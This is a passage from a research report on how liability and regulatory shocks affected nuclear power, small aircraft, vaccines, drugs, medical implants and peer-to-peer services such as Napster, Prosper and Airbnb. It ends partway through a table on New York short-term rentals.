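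Utilities probably stopped ordering plants when they did because demand was growing more slowly, and they cut nuclear plants first because nuclear costs were rising. The slowdown alone would have caused a pause in nuclear orders, as it did for coal, but not a three-decade gap. Regulation caused a large part of the rise in cost, though no study reliably measures how much. Montgomery and Quirk, writing before Three Mile Island, concluded that supply bottlenecks explained most of the increase until 1970, and that licensing changes, many of them won by opponents, explained most of it afterwards.

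### Chernobyl and political systems

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, tested whether nuclear construction slowed more after the accident in democracies, where voters and lobbyists can more easily influence approvals. They used yearly data on the 34 countries that had ever built a nuclear power plant, and classed 15 of them as democracies using a standard index of democracy for 1985.

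For each country, they compared the average yearly change in the number of operating reactors before and after the accident. They repeated the comparison with an adjustment for national income per person, and again with an adjustment for each country's long-run trend. The table gives the change in reactors added per country per year.

| | No adjustment | Adjusted for income | Adjusted for trend |
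|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 countries | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 other countries | +0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the +0.01. The unadjusted figure for democracies amounts to about ten fewer additional reactors a year across the 15 countries.

The estimates probably overstate the effect of Chernobyl, because a reactor opens years after its owner orders it. In 1985 the United States had 90 of the 294 reactors in democracies. Every American reactor that eventually opened was ordered before 1975, and plants begun in the mid-1970s took about 11 years to build. Openings would therefore have dwindled in the late 1980s even without Chernobyl.

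Makarin and colleagues have more direct evidence that the accident changed politics. After Chernobyl, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, a pattern that did not exist before. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches. An earlier version of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Those delays could have deterred new orders in countries that were still building, but US orders had stopped eight years before Chernobyl.

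### China kept building

Between the 1960s and the 2000s, the cost of building a nuclear plant rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) used public records of plant costs and found that the cost in China had halved by the early 2000s and has stayed roughly level since. China had 58 operating reactors in 2024 and more than 30 under construction. Its government has approved about ten new ones a year since 2022, and builders usually finish a reactor in five to six years.

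Liu and colleagues give most of the credit to a gradual switch from imported parts to Chinese ones. Chinese companies began with civil engineering and simple components in the 1990s and moved on to reactor cores and other safety-critical parts after 2005. Some Chinese-made components, such as tubes and pumps, cost half as much as imports. State-owned builders also had cheap loans and stable electricity prices, and a central regulator kept the rules steady and helped standardise designs.

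After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, China adopted advanced safety features faster, and its construction costs did not jump. Stricter safety requirements therefore don't have to cause cost increases like those in the United States, at least when the state owns the builders and demand is growing fast. The comparison can't isolate the effect of licensing, because China also differed from the United States in finance, ownership and demand.

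The Chinese figures also need caution. Eash-Gates and colleagues warned that independently checked cost data for China, Japan and South Korea were largely missing, and exchange rates make comparisons between countries rough. South Korea's record is similar, however. In 1984, its government launched a programme to build one standard design repeatedly. Pielke estimates that the country's real costs fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for a reactor begun in 1972 to $1,690 for reactors begun in 1997, and have risen slightly since.

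### Construction collapsed, but output grew

American nuclear output more than doubled between the aftermath of the Three Mile Island accident and 1990. In July 1976 utilities had 134 reactors in licensing, construction or testing, in addition to the 59 operating at the end of that year. Many of the 134 never opened, but most of those that did were much larger than the older reactors. Output has been nearly flat since 2006, at 769 to 809 terawatt-hours a year. China's output grew from nothing in the early 1990s to 488 terawatt-hours in 2025.

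American nuclear power contracted after the shocks if measured by new reactor orders, which fell from 33 in 1974 to four in 1975, but not if measured by electricity generation, which kept growing for well over a decade. Existing reactors cost little to run, so their owners had good reason to keep them open. Owners also got more electricity out of them, and in 2024 the American fleet produced 92 percent of what it could have produced at full power all year.

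The long gap in construction made restarting harder. Utilities began two projects in the 2010s, each with two reactors. The owners of the South Carolina project abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The other, at the Vogtle site in Georgia, cost about $35 billion instead of the planned $14 billion.

According to a US Department of Energy review cited by Pielke, Vogtle's overruns came from unfinished engineering, late deliveries, components that failed their tests, and workers who had no experience because nobody had built a reactor for 30 years. This fits the view of the research group AI Impacts that less deployment slows a technology's development. Vogtle's second new reactor went more smoothly and cost less than its first, so some learning was still possible.

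### Licensing reform in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One told the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. The government aims to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. A few weeks later Trump fired one of the NRC's commissioners, Chris Hanson, without giving a cause. Lovering argues in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that political control over the regulator could turn the public against nuclear power and so undo some of the gains from faster licensing.

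SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again* describes a change under consideration at the NRC that would let some companies leave out the thick containment building if they could show on paper that the reactor would be just as safe. The agency was also considering exempting plants from emergency planning for the surrounding area. The physicist Edwin Lyman, a longtime critic of the industry, said the United States was adopting practices the NRC had identified as Soviet flaws after Chernobyl.

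Demand for nuclear power has grown too. Technology companies want it for their data centres, and the war with Iran has made governments keener on it (Isachenkov, 2026, *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again*). In October 2025 the US government struck an $80 billion deal for new plants, according to a Reuters report cited on MIT's climate website (MIT Climate, 2026).

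The Department of Energy has estimated that suppliers need firm orders for five to ten reactors of a single design before they will invest enough to bring costs down. At Vogtle's price, $80 billion would pay for between four and five reactors. Even at China's construction speed, a reactor begun in 2026 would not open until 2031 or 2032, so it will be years before anyone can measure what the new rules have saved.

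## What happened to small aircraft, vaccines and medical products when liability and approval costs rose?

Courts made it easier to sue American manufacturers over injuries in the 1960s and 1970s, and the makers of several products then faced many claims. Congress later limited the claims against some of these products, which lets researchers compare them before, during and after the shock.

### Small aircraft

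American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. These are civil aircraft that airlines don't fly, and most of those shipped in 1978 were propeller planes with piston engines. AIN (2024) puts shipments in the mid-1980s at about 2,500. Cessna stopped building piston aircraft in 1986, and Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991.

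Small-aircraft makers' yearly spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. No federal time limit protected a manufacturer, so the family of a pilot who died in a 40-year-old plane could sue the company that had built it. In 1987 Beech, Cessna and Piper each put their liability costs at between $70,000 and $100,000 for every aircraft they built. For comparison, the average new single-engine piston plane cost nearly $112,000 in 1990.

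The companies' per-aircraft figure overstates how much lawsuits explain, because it is high partly as a result of the collapse in sales. Most claims came from planes already flying, so the total did not shrink when sales did. Spread over 18,000 aircraft, the $210 million would have come to about $12,000 each, but manufacturers shipped only about 1,500 in 1986, so it came to $140,000 each.

Legal costs were also still modest when the decline began. If they grew at a steady rate between 1976 and 1986, they were about $57 million in 1980, or less than $5,000 for each of the roughly 11,900 aircraft shipped that year. Annual shipments had already fallen by a third since 1978, and by 1982 they had fallen by three-quarters, to about 4,300.

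The aviation experts whom GAO consulted named several other causes. Each fits part of the record.

| Possible cause | When it applied | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Recession and high interest rates | 1980 to 1982 | Shipments did not recover when the economy did |
| Fuel prices | Peaked around 1981, fell sharply in 1986 | Shipments stayed low when fuel was cheap |
| Loss of the investment tax credit | Congress repealed it in 1986 | Shipments had already fallen by more than 85 percent |
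| Plentiful used aircraft | Throughout the 1980s | Should have faded as the planes aged |
| Lawsuits | Costs rose from 1976 to 1986 | Cost per plane was small when the decline began |

The recession and interest rates probably started the collapse, and lawsuits probably did most to prevent a recovery. Used planes made the effect of lawsuits worse, because a small plane can last 30 years or more, and buyers who disliked the price of a new one could choose from the thousands built every year in the 1970s. But demand for new planes had not vanished. From 1989 to 1992, Americans registered more new single-engine planes built by amateurs from kits than planes from the traditional factories. Someone who assembles a kit is legally the plane's manufacturer, so the kit's seller avoids much of the liability risk.

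Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, attribute a 90 percent fall in small-aircraft sales to liability, which is nearly the whole decline. That estimate looks too high given the timing. They also found that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000, so the lawsuits may have made flying more dangerous.

Congress passed the *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* to protect manufacturers from lawsuits over planes that have fewer than 20 seats and are more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, calculated that the law immediately ended manufacturers' liability for about 65 percent of the fleet. One large manufacturer told GAO that it had about 900 open lawsuits in the early 1980s and about 80 by 2001.

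Cessna reopened its piston production lines in 1996 and had shipped 3,000 aircraft by 2001. The aviation journalist Warwick reported that piston shipments rose from just under 500 in 1994 to more than 1,500 about four years later. Total shipments reached 2,816 in 2000. The economy was also booming, and companies had begun buying shares in business jets, but shared jets can't explain the rise in piston sales.

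The recovery was still small, since 2,816 aircraft is about 16 percent of the 1978 figure. New planes also became dearer. A piston model cost $220,000 on average in 1999, compared with $162,000 five years earlier. Allowing for inflation, that was a rise of a quarter, which manufacturers attributed partly to better equipment. GAMA, the manufacturers' trade association, counted 1,782 piston planes delivered in 2025, including those from foreign makers. By the time the law passed, after 16 years of decline, many people who might have learned to fly had taken up other hobbies.

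Small-aircraft production therefore contracted, but flying did not. Americans flew 22 percent fewer hours in these aircraft in 1994 than in 1985, and by 1999 the total was slightly above its level of the late 1980s. (The government changed its method of counting hours in 1995, so the comparison is rough.)

Owners of old planes seem to have flown more safely once manufacturers were no longer liable. Helland and Tabarrok followed planes as they turned 18, when owners lost the right to sue the manufacturer but the plane's design stayed the same. In the later published version, as Tabarrok described it in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent. Owners flew less, flew less often at night, and were more likely to file flight plans and wear seat belts.

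### The whooping-cough vaccine

In the early 1980s, American doctors gave children the DTP vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A 1982 television documentary linked the whooping-cough part to brain damage, and many parents sued. Later studies found little support for the link, although the vaccine did cause more pain and fever than the version that replaced it. The suits filed in 1984 demanded $1.3 billion, more than 20 times that year's sales, according to Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019). Companies would never have had to pay the full amount, but they could not know how much they would owe.

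The vaccine's price rose with the liability risk. Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter, reported from a congressional hearing in December 1984 that the price had risen by 2,000 percent in two years. Lederle, the main seller, charged $2.80 for a dose that cost it 20 cents, and its price reached $11.40 in 1986.

Other companies pulled back. Wyeth sold its vaccine to Lederle at cost instead of marketing it, and Connaught supplied only the governments and hospitals it already had contracts with. The National Academies reported in 1985 that Lederle had for a time been the only commercial distributor. When two of Lederle's batches failed the company's own quality checks, the country ran short of vaccine, and federal health officials asked doctors to postpone the doses normally given at 18 months and at four to six years.

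Few children seem to have missed the main course of injections. Federal surveys found that about two-thirds of children aged one to four had received at least three doses in 1980, and almost as many had in 1985. Schools required the vaccine, so parents and clinics kept buying it at the higher price. British families faced no such requirement, and publicity about the same alleged brain damage frightened many of them. The share of children in Britain vaccinated against whooping cough fell from about 80 percent in 1974 to about 30 percent in 1980. Parents' fear caused that contraction, and lawsuits played little part.

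The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a fund for injured children, financed by a tax on each dose. Families must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer, and do not have to prove fault to receive compensation from it. The tax on DTP began in January 1988 at $4.56 a dose. Lederle halved the amount it added to its own price for legal risk, from $5.24 to $2.62, but the tax was larger than this cut, so the vaccine's total price at first rose about 25 percent. Pink Sheet reported that the company's president told a Senate hearing in March 1988 that it would cut the price further only when lawsuits declined.

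Prices did decline. Lederle later charged $5.41, and even with the tax the vaccine cost 13 percent less than in 1986. The number of makers did not recover in the same way. According to the National Academies' *Investing in New and Improved Vaccines*, about a dozen organisations made vaccines for American children in the early 1970s. By 1993 four companies made nearly all of them. Two of the four made DTP, as did the states of Massachusetts and Michigan.

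The 1986 law may also have encouraged research. Galasso and Luo cite work by Amy Finkelstein, who found that three policies that made existing vaccines more profitable, including the law's compensation fund, led to 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines.

### Bendectin

Bendectin, a combination of vitamin B6 and an antihistamine, was the only prescription drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved for morning sickness. At its peak, about a quarter of pregnant American women took it. From the late 1970s, parents of children with birth defects sued its maker, Merrell Dow. The company had not yet lost a case when it withdrew the drug in June 1983, but its legal costs were almost as high as its revenue from the drug, according to Viscusi, Moore and Albright (1994), in *A Statistical Profile of Pharmaceutical Industry Liability, 1976-1989*.

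The FDA had not asked for Bendectin's withdrawal. Its expert advisers reviewed the evidence in 1980 and did not find that the drug caused birth defects. A pooled analysis in 1994 found that babies whose mothers had taken Bendectin were no more likely to have a malformation than other babies. The national rate of birth defects also did not fall after the drug was withdrawn.

The litigation continued after Merrell Dow withdrew the drug, because women who had already taken it could still sue. The company faced 1,319 new federal cases in 1985, two years after the withdrawal. In 1986 it lost 11 federal cases, with an average award of $7.1 million before appeals. It got nearly all the verdicts against it overturned on appeal.

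Doctors in Canada had the same scientific evidence and kept prescribing the drug under another name. In April 2013 the FDA approved the combination again, as Diclegis, from the Canadian company that had kept selling it. The product had not been sold in the United States for 30 years. Use of the ingredients probably fell by less, since women could still buy vitamin B6 and the antihistamine separately without a prescription, though few had a doctor or a label advising them to.

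### Contraceptive coils

A. H. Robins sold the Dalkon Shield, a plastic contraceptive coil placed in the womb, in the United States from 1971 to 1974. Its string could draw bacteria upwards, and many users suffered serious infections, some of them fatal. About 195,000 people eventually made claims. The company went bankrupt in 1985 and later set up a fund of almost $3 billion to pay them.

Other companies then left the market, although their coils did not have the faulty string. Viscusi recounts that G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four lawsuits over the Copper-7. The Copper-7 brought in only $11 million a year, and Searle stopped selling it in 1986. That left a single coil on the American market, which women had to replace every year. In 1988, a small company formed to sell a new copper coil brought it to market, with a long consent form for users to sign.

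About 7 percent of American women who used contraception relied on an IUD in 1982, according to the government's family surveys. The share fell to 2 percent in 1988 and less than 1 percent in 1995. It passed 10 percent in the mid-2010s, after a hormonal IUD came on the market and the generation that remembered the Dalkon Shield grew older.

The American market for coils shrank, partly because of lawsuits and partly because women and doctors distrusted coils after the infections. The two causes are hard to separate, since Searle's decision depended on expected sales as well as expected claims. Outside the United States, coils remained one of the most common methods of contraception throughout this period. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1990 that liability had also discouraged American companies from developing new contraceptives.

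### How large the legal cost has to be

Average liability costs were a small share of sales in the drug industry, which made several of these products. Viscusi and colleagues found that federal jury awards against American drug companies peaked in 1986 at 0.05 percent of sales. That figure leaves out state courts, settlements and lawyers' fees, so the true burden was larger, but it would still have been small. The products that disappeared had much higher liability costs relative to their sales.

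| Product | Legal cost | Compared with sales | What the seller did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper-7 coil | $1.5 million in a year | 14 percent | Left the market |
| Bendectin | Spending in the years before 1983 | Almost 100 percent | Left the market |
| DuPont's implant material | More than $40 million over ten years | Thousands of times sales | Stopped supplying permanent implants |
| DTP vaccine | $1.3 billion claimed in 1984 | More than 20 times sales | Lederle stayed and raised its price |

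For the Copper-7 and the vaccine, whether the seller left the market depended on more than legal costs as a share of sales. Searle stopped selling the Copper-7 when legal costs were 14 percent of sales, probably because it had watched Robins go bankrupt and feared that four lawsuits would become thousands. Lederle could keep selling the vaccine because its buyers had no alternative and would pay several times the old price.

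In the 1990s, Viscusi and the economist Michael Moore compared how much large American manufacturers spent on liability insurance and on research in the 1980s, both as a share of sales. According to Viscusi (2012), *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, companies with higher liability costs spent more on research when those costs were low or moderate, but less when they were very high. For a company with average liability costs, the effect was an increase in research spending of about 15 percent.

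As liability costs rise, research probably increases at first because a company can lower its legal costs with a safer design. Once expected claims exceed the most a redesign could save, dropping the product is cheaper, and research on it stops.

The rising half of the curve may not show that liability costs increase research, because the causation could run the other way. Companies with many new products may attract more lawsuits and also spend more on research. Viscusi and Moore found that liability costs were higher in industries with many patents or rapid technical change, and Viscusi concedes that causality is difficult to sort out. The data also cover whole companies, so they would show no fall in research if a manufacturer dropped one dangerous product and spent the money on another.

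### Implants after suppliers left

Galasso and Luo's study of medical implants provides better evidence of causation, because the lawsuits were unexpected and hit the suppliers of materials, while the study measured invention by the firms that bought from them. They found a 36 percent fall in implant patents using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same years in an unaffected group.

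Researchers sorted 46,645 American patents on medical devices from 1985 to 1995 into 2,696 narrow technical classes. A computer program searched each patent's text for words such as "implantable" and "prosthesis". A class went into the implant group if at least 80 percent of its patents concerned implants. The researchers left out the jaw and breast implants that had caused the lawsuits, since patients and doctors might have turned against those products anyway.

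The calculation then takes four averages. Before 1990, an implant class produced 0.52 fewer patents a year than another class. After 1990, the other classes averaged 2.06 patents a year, so without the shock the implant classes should have averaged

2.06 − 0.52 = 1.54

Implant classes averaged about 0.98 patents a year, 36 percent below the expected 1.54. Implant patenting had not been diverging from patenting in the other classes in the five years before 1990. The gap then widened steadily to almost 0.9 patents a year by 1995, as more suppliers left.

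Several other explanations account for little or none of the fall in implant patenting. Hospital surveys show no fall in implant operations, as there would have been if patients had become afraid of implants. Companies moving their researchers from implants to other devices can account for at most 17 percent of the effect, because the loss was only slightly smaller among companies that worked on only one kind of device. Foreign companies could buy from suppliers whom American patients were unlikely to sue, and their implant patenting fell by much less than that of American companies. In British patent data, the effect for non-American companies was close to zero.

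Applications for FDA approval of new high-risk implants also fell, by about half on Galasso and Luo's preferred estimate. That meets the threshold for a contraction, but the fall was in new products, and the number of implants that surgeons put into patients did not drop.

Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in August 1998. It lets suppliers of raw materials leave a lawsuit early if they had no part in designing or making the implant and their material was not defective. Implant patenting by American companies returned to its old level relative to other devices within four or five years. It did not rise above that level, as it would have if inventors had only postponed their work. The evidence for the law's effect is weaker than the evidence for the shock, because by then device makers had also found other suppliers and offered them better insurance.

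The same thing could happen wherever a few large companies supply a general-purpose input to many small, risky buyers. Galasso and Luo mention AI and robotics as examples.

Lawsuits against the makers of a product have milder effects. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020 and recorded when each faced a mass lawsuit. During the litigation, which lasted seven years on average, a company was about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the category under litigation. Its competitors in that category also slowed down, but by less. The companies did not slow down in other categories, they patented as much as before, and new products returned soon after the litigation ended.

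Companies that introduce riskier products might both attract lawsuits and slow down for other reasons. To isolate the effect of lawsuits, Galasso and Luo used two rules that changed the chance of a suit for reasons unrelated to a company's plans. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept some reports of device failures in a database closed to the public, so lawyers had less information about devices in those categories. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled that patients could not use state law to sue over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, and suits against those devices fell. Both comparisons confirmed the slowdown. Devices that companies introduced during and after litigation were also safer than their earlier ones, which is a goal of liability law.

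### Drug approval after 1962

Approval rules raise costs before a product has any users, so they mostly affect which products companies introduce. The main American example is the 1962 drug law, which Congress passed after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. Companies already had to show that a new drug was safe. The new law also required them to prove with controlled studies that the drug worked, and it ended a rule that let a drug go on sale after 60 days if the FDA had not objected.

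The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the effect of the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Based on how the number of new drugs had depended on the size of the drug market before 1962, he predicted about 41 new drugs a year for later years. The actual average was 16, about 60 percent fewer. Peltzman argued that few of the missing drugs would have been useless, and that the law therefore harmed patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines would have.

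Critics of Peltzman's estimate point out that new drugs were already becoming less frequent in the last years before the law, so part of the fall may have had other causes. They also object that his prediction had no comparison group. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas used Britain as a comparison, since regulation tightened less there. Between 1960 and 1970, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen as much as the British one anyway, American regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. That is a large effect, but smaller than one would estimate from the American figures alone.

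The 1962 law looks less like a turning point in longer-run data. Scannell and colleagues found in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. The decline began before the law and continued for decades after it, through periods when the FDA became faster. They suggest causes besides regulation, such as the growing number of effective older drugs that a new one has to beat.

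Peltzman's view that few ineffective drugs were on sale before 1962 has held up worst. The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938. The agency reviewed more than 3,400 of those products and judged about 1,050 ineffective. Some of the drugs that never appeared after 1962 would probably have been ineffective too, so counting them all as losses exaggerates the harm. Proof that a drug works can also make doctors more willing to prescribe it.

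The evidence on medical devices is better. Galasso and Luo cite a 2023 study by Parker Rogers, which found that more new technologies followed when the FDA moved some types of device into categories with lighter requirements. That supports the general direction of Peltzman's result, though devices are usually cheaper to test than drugs.

The number of new drugs a year fell by more than half within ten years of the law, and the law was probably responsible for a good part of the decline. Prescriptions kept rising because patients kept using drugs already on the market. The FDA did not approve more than 41 new drugs in a year until 1996, when it approved 53. Four years earlier, Congress had let it charge companies fees and hire more reviewers.

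## What happened to peer-to-peer services after courts and regulators acted?

In a peer-to-peer service, users supply each other, and a company or a protocol (a shared set of technical rules) connects them. Napster users copied songs from one another's computers, Prosper users lent each other money, and Airbnb users rent out their homes. When Cessna stopped building small planes, nobody else could supply a Cessna, but the users of a peer-to-peer service still have their songs, savings or spare rooms after the company that connected them is gone.

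### Napster's index

Napster's program, released in 1999, sent the company's servers a list of the music files on each user's computer whenever that user logged on. The servers merged these lists into one directory and handled every search. As *Summary of the Ninth Circuit’s Decision* explains, a search checked only the text of the file names, including any typing errors. The searcher then copied the song directly from another user's computer.

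Record companies sued, and in July 2000 a federal judge ordered Napster to stop helping users copy the companies' songs. Napster appealed, and in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that Napster was probably liable but told the record companies to list the files they wanted blocked. Users got around Napster's filter by misspelling titles. In July 2001 the judge told Napster to stay offline until the filter caught everything, and the free service, which about 26 million people worldwide had used that February, never came back.

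### Networks without an index

Gnutella, a protocol that appeared in 2000, had no central directory to close. Each computer on the network stays connected to a few others and passes searches along. If every computer has four connections and a search travels up to seven steps, it reaches at most

4 + 12 + 36 + 108 + 324 + 972 + 2,916 = 4,372 computers

Any computer that has the song replies to the search. A company may have written the program, but its machines take no part in the search, so the network keeps working if the company closes.

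According to the Congressional Research Service, the music and film industries had won nearly all their earlier cases, including those against Napster and a similar service called Aimster. But the Ninth Circuit sided with Grokster and StreamCast, which gave away programs for file-sharing networks without a central index. The court reasoned that the companies did not control what users copied and that their programs had lawful uses. The Supreme Court had protected the makers of video recorders in 1984 because their machines also had lawful uses.

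The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2005. It held in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* that a company is liable for its users' copying if it distributes a product in order to promote that copying. The film studios and record companies therefore needed evidence of intent. They could show that both defendants had courted former Napster users and that neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files. They also needed evidence that users had infringed copyright, and the Court found evidence of infringement "on a gigantic scale".

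Grokster closed that November. By then people had downloaded more than 100 million copies of the two companies' programs, and no court could recall them. Figures from the market-research firm NPD, reported in MacTech's *With Limewire shuttered, peer-to-peer music sharing declines* (2011), imply that about 28 million Americans were still downloading music from peer-to-peer services in late 2007, slightly more than Napster's worldwide audience at its peak.

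### LimeWire and the paid alternatives

LimeWire was the most popular program on the Gnutella network. On 26 October 2010 a federal judge in New York, applying the Grokster rule, ordered its maker to disable searching, downloading and uploading. The table combines NPD figures from MacTech and *Music Piracy Down After LimeWire Closure*. The user number in the middle column is calculated from the percentages.

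| | Oct–Dec 2007 | Jul–Sep 2010 | Oct–Dec 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US internet users on file-sharing services | 16% | 12% | 9% |
| People downloading music | 28 million | about 21 million | 16 million |
| Tracks per person | 35 | not given | 18 |
| Share of them using LimeWire | not given | 56% | 32% |

People downloaded about 980 million tracks from peer-to-peer services in the last quarter of 2007 and about 290 million three years later, estimated by multiplying the number of users by the average number of tracks each downloaded. This 70 percent fall counts as a contraction, but the law did not cause all of it. The share of internet users on these services had already fallen by four percentage points before the injunction, and it fell by another three in the quarter when the injunction took effect.

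Paid downloads probably explain part of the earlier, slower decline. Apple opened its iTunes music store in 2003, and American sales of single tracks rose from about 840 million in 2007 to 1.17 billion in 2010. Lawsuits against individual file sharers may explain another part. Neither explains the sudden drop at the end of 2010. Paid track sales grew by only about 1 percent that year, and Spotify's streaming service did not reach the United States until July 2011. The injunction was probably the main cause of the drop, and streaming later gave people a reason not to return to file sharing.

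Few of LimeWire's users seem to have switched to another file-sharing program immediately. By the survey's percentages, LimeWire lost about seven million users between the last two quarters, while u-Torrent and FrostWire, a rival built from LimeWire's published code, together gained only about 1.4 million. The actual loss may have been larger, because the last quarter included the weeks before the injunction.

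The survey is open to doubt. Techdirt's *Drop In P2P File Sharing Due To Limewire Shutdown A Pyrrhic Victory* pointed out that NPD relied on self-reports and worked for the entertainment industry. Some respondents may also have become less willing to admit to file sharing after a well-publicised court order.

### Registered loans in the United States

Prosper, which opened in 2006, let borrowers post loan requests and lenders bid to fund them. Each lender received a note that paid out only if the borrower repaid. Prosper charged borrowers 1 to 3 percent of the loan and lenders 1 percent a year. It had arranged about $174 million in loans by late 2008, according to Vator's *SEC calls for Prosper to shut down*.

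The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, treated the notes as securities, like shares or bonds. On 24 November 2008 it ruled (*In the Matter of Prosper Marketplace, Inc*) that Prosper had broken the law by selling them without registration. Prosper had applied to register a year earlier. According to the State of Connecticut, the unregistered sales ended on 14 October 2008 and the SEC approved the registration on 10 July 2009. Sales resumed three days later, so the legal shock stopped new lending by the public for about nine months.

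NASAA, the association of state regulators, also announced a settlement under which Prosper paid $1 million and agreed not to sell notes in any state until it had met that state's registration rules. Prosper's larger rival, LendingClub, had stopped taking new money from lenders in April 2008, before the SEC acted against Prosper, and reopened as a registered seller that October.

Both companies then grew. In 2015 alone, Prosper arranged about $3.7 billion in loans, more than 20 times its total before the order, and LendingClub arranged about $8.4 billion. American peer-to-peer lending did not shrink or stall, although by 2015 banks and investment funds supplied most of the money. LendingClub stopped selling notes to individuals at the end of 2020, when it was buying a bank that could fund loans from deposits. Individuals still invested through Prosper. The SEC's *Silicon Valley Company Settles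 Fraud Charge for Misstating Returns to Investors* reports a penalty against Prosper for overstating returns to tens of thousands of individual investors.

### China's lending platforms

From 2012 the Chinese government encouraged peer-to-peer lending platforms, hoping they would help small businesses that banks neglected. Huang reports in *Why Did the Peer-to-Peer Lending Market Fail in China?* that between 2013 and 2018 China's peer-to-peer lending volume exceeded that of the rest of the world combined. By late 2020 China had no such platforms left.

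Counts of platforms at the peak range from 3,600 to 6,000. The lowest comes from Caixin's *Charts of the Day* (2019), which used an industry data firm's tally of platforms operating at the same time. Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020) gives the regulator's figure of about 5,000. The first two rows of the table use Caixin's tally, and the rest use the regulator's figures as reported by China Banking News.

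| Date | Platforms operating |
|---|---|
| November 2015 | more than 3,600 |
| September 2019 | 646 |
| End of June 2020 | 29 |
| End of August 2020 | 15 |
| Mid-October 2020 | 6 |
| Mid-November 2020 | 0 |

Fraud was common among peer-to-peer lending platforms in China. Ezubao, one of the largest, took about 50 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) from 900,000 investors before police closed it around the start of 2016. Statista's *Total number of problematic peer-to-peer lending platforms in China* (2021) reports that in more than 40 percent of recorded problem cases the operator had run away.

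In August 2016 regulators ruled that platforms could only match lenders with borrowers. They could no longer pool investors' money or guarantee returns, and they had to register with local authorities. Regulators then kept postponing registration and never completed it for any platform.

The timing gives a rough idea of how much of the collapse came from platform failures and how much from regulation. An official said in early November 2020 that borrowers and loans had declined for 28 months in a row (Caixin, *China's 4-Year Crackdown Leaves Just Three P2P Lenders Standing*, 2020). The decline therefore began around July 2018, when many platforms were collapsing and investors were rushing to withdraw their money. Monthly lending fell from an average of about 230 billion yuan in 2017 to about 110 billion in September 2018 and 70 billion a year later.

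The peer-to-peer lending market halved within months of the run, before regulators began ordering the surviving platforms to shrink in early 2019. Fraud and lost confidence probably caused at least half of the decline. Regulators then closed what remained of the market, which was still lending at about 30 percent of its 2017 rate. The decline can't be divided exactly between fraud and regulation, because the 2016 rules also exposed fraud. They banned pooling, and a platform that paid old investors with new investors' money could not survive that ban.

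Investors fared badly. The regulator put unpaid debts at more than 800 billion yuan in August 2020, and Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021) reported that police had recovered about a tenth as much. China ended lending between individuals on platforms, but borrowers could still get loans online. By mid-2020 the payments company Ant Group had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of outstanding consumer loans, nearly all funded by banks and other investors.

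### New York's registration law

Since the late 1960s, New York City has allowed stays of under 30 days in ordinary homes only if the permanent occupant is present and takes in no more than two guests. Many Airbnb hosts ignored the rule, and inspectors had to catch them one at a time. Local Law 18, which the city began to enforce in September 2023, requires hosts to register and forbids booking companies to process payments for unregistered homes. In *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host Legal Short-Term*, the New York City Office of Special Enforcement denies that this is a ban, on the grounds that the law "simply prevents rentals that were already illegal".

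Lung (2024), in *Airbnb asks NYC to roll back short-term rental law*, reported a count by the data firm AirDNA. WNYC's *These Bed-Stuy blocks lost 80% of their Airbnbs* (2024) describes a count that journalists made from Airbnb's website. CRE Daily's *NYC Short-Term Rentals Still Down 85% Since 2023 Crackdown* compares earlier listings with registered hosts. *Special Interests vs. the Public Interest* (Salinger, Latham and colleagues, 2024), which Airbnb commissioned, uses the company's booking records to count guest-nights, so two people staying two nights count as four.

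| Measure | Before | After | Fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term Airbnb listings | about 22,000 | 3,700 | 83% | Lung |
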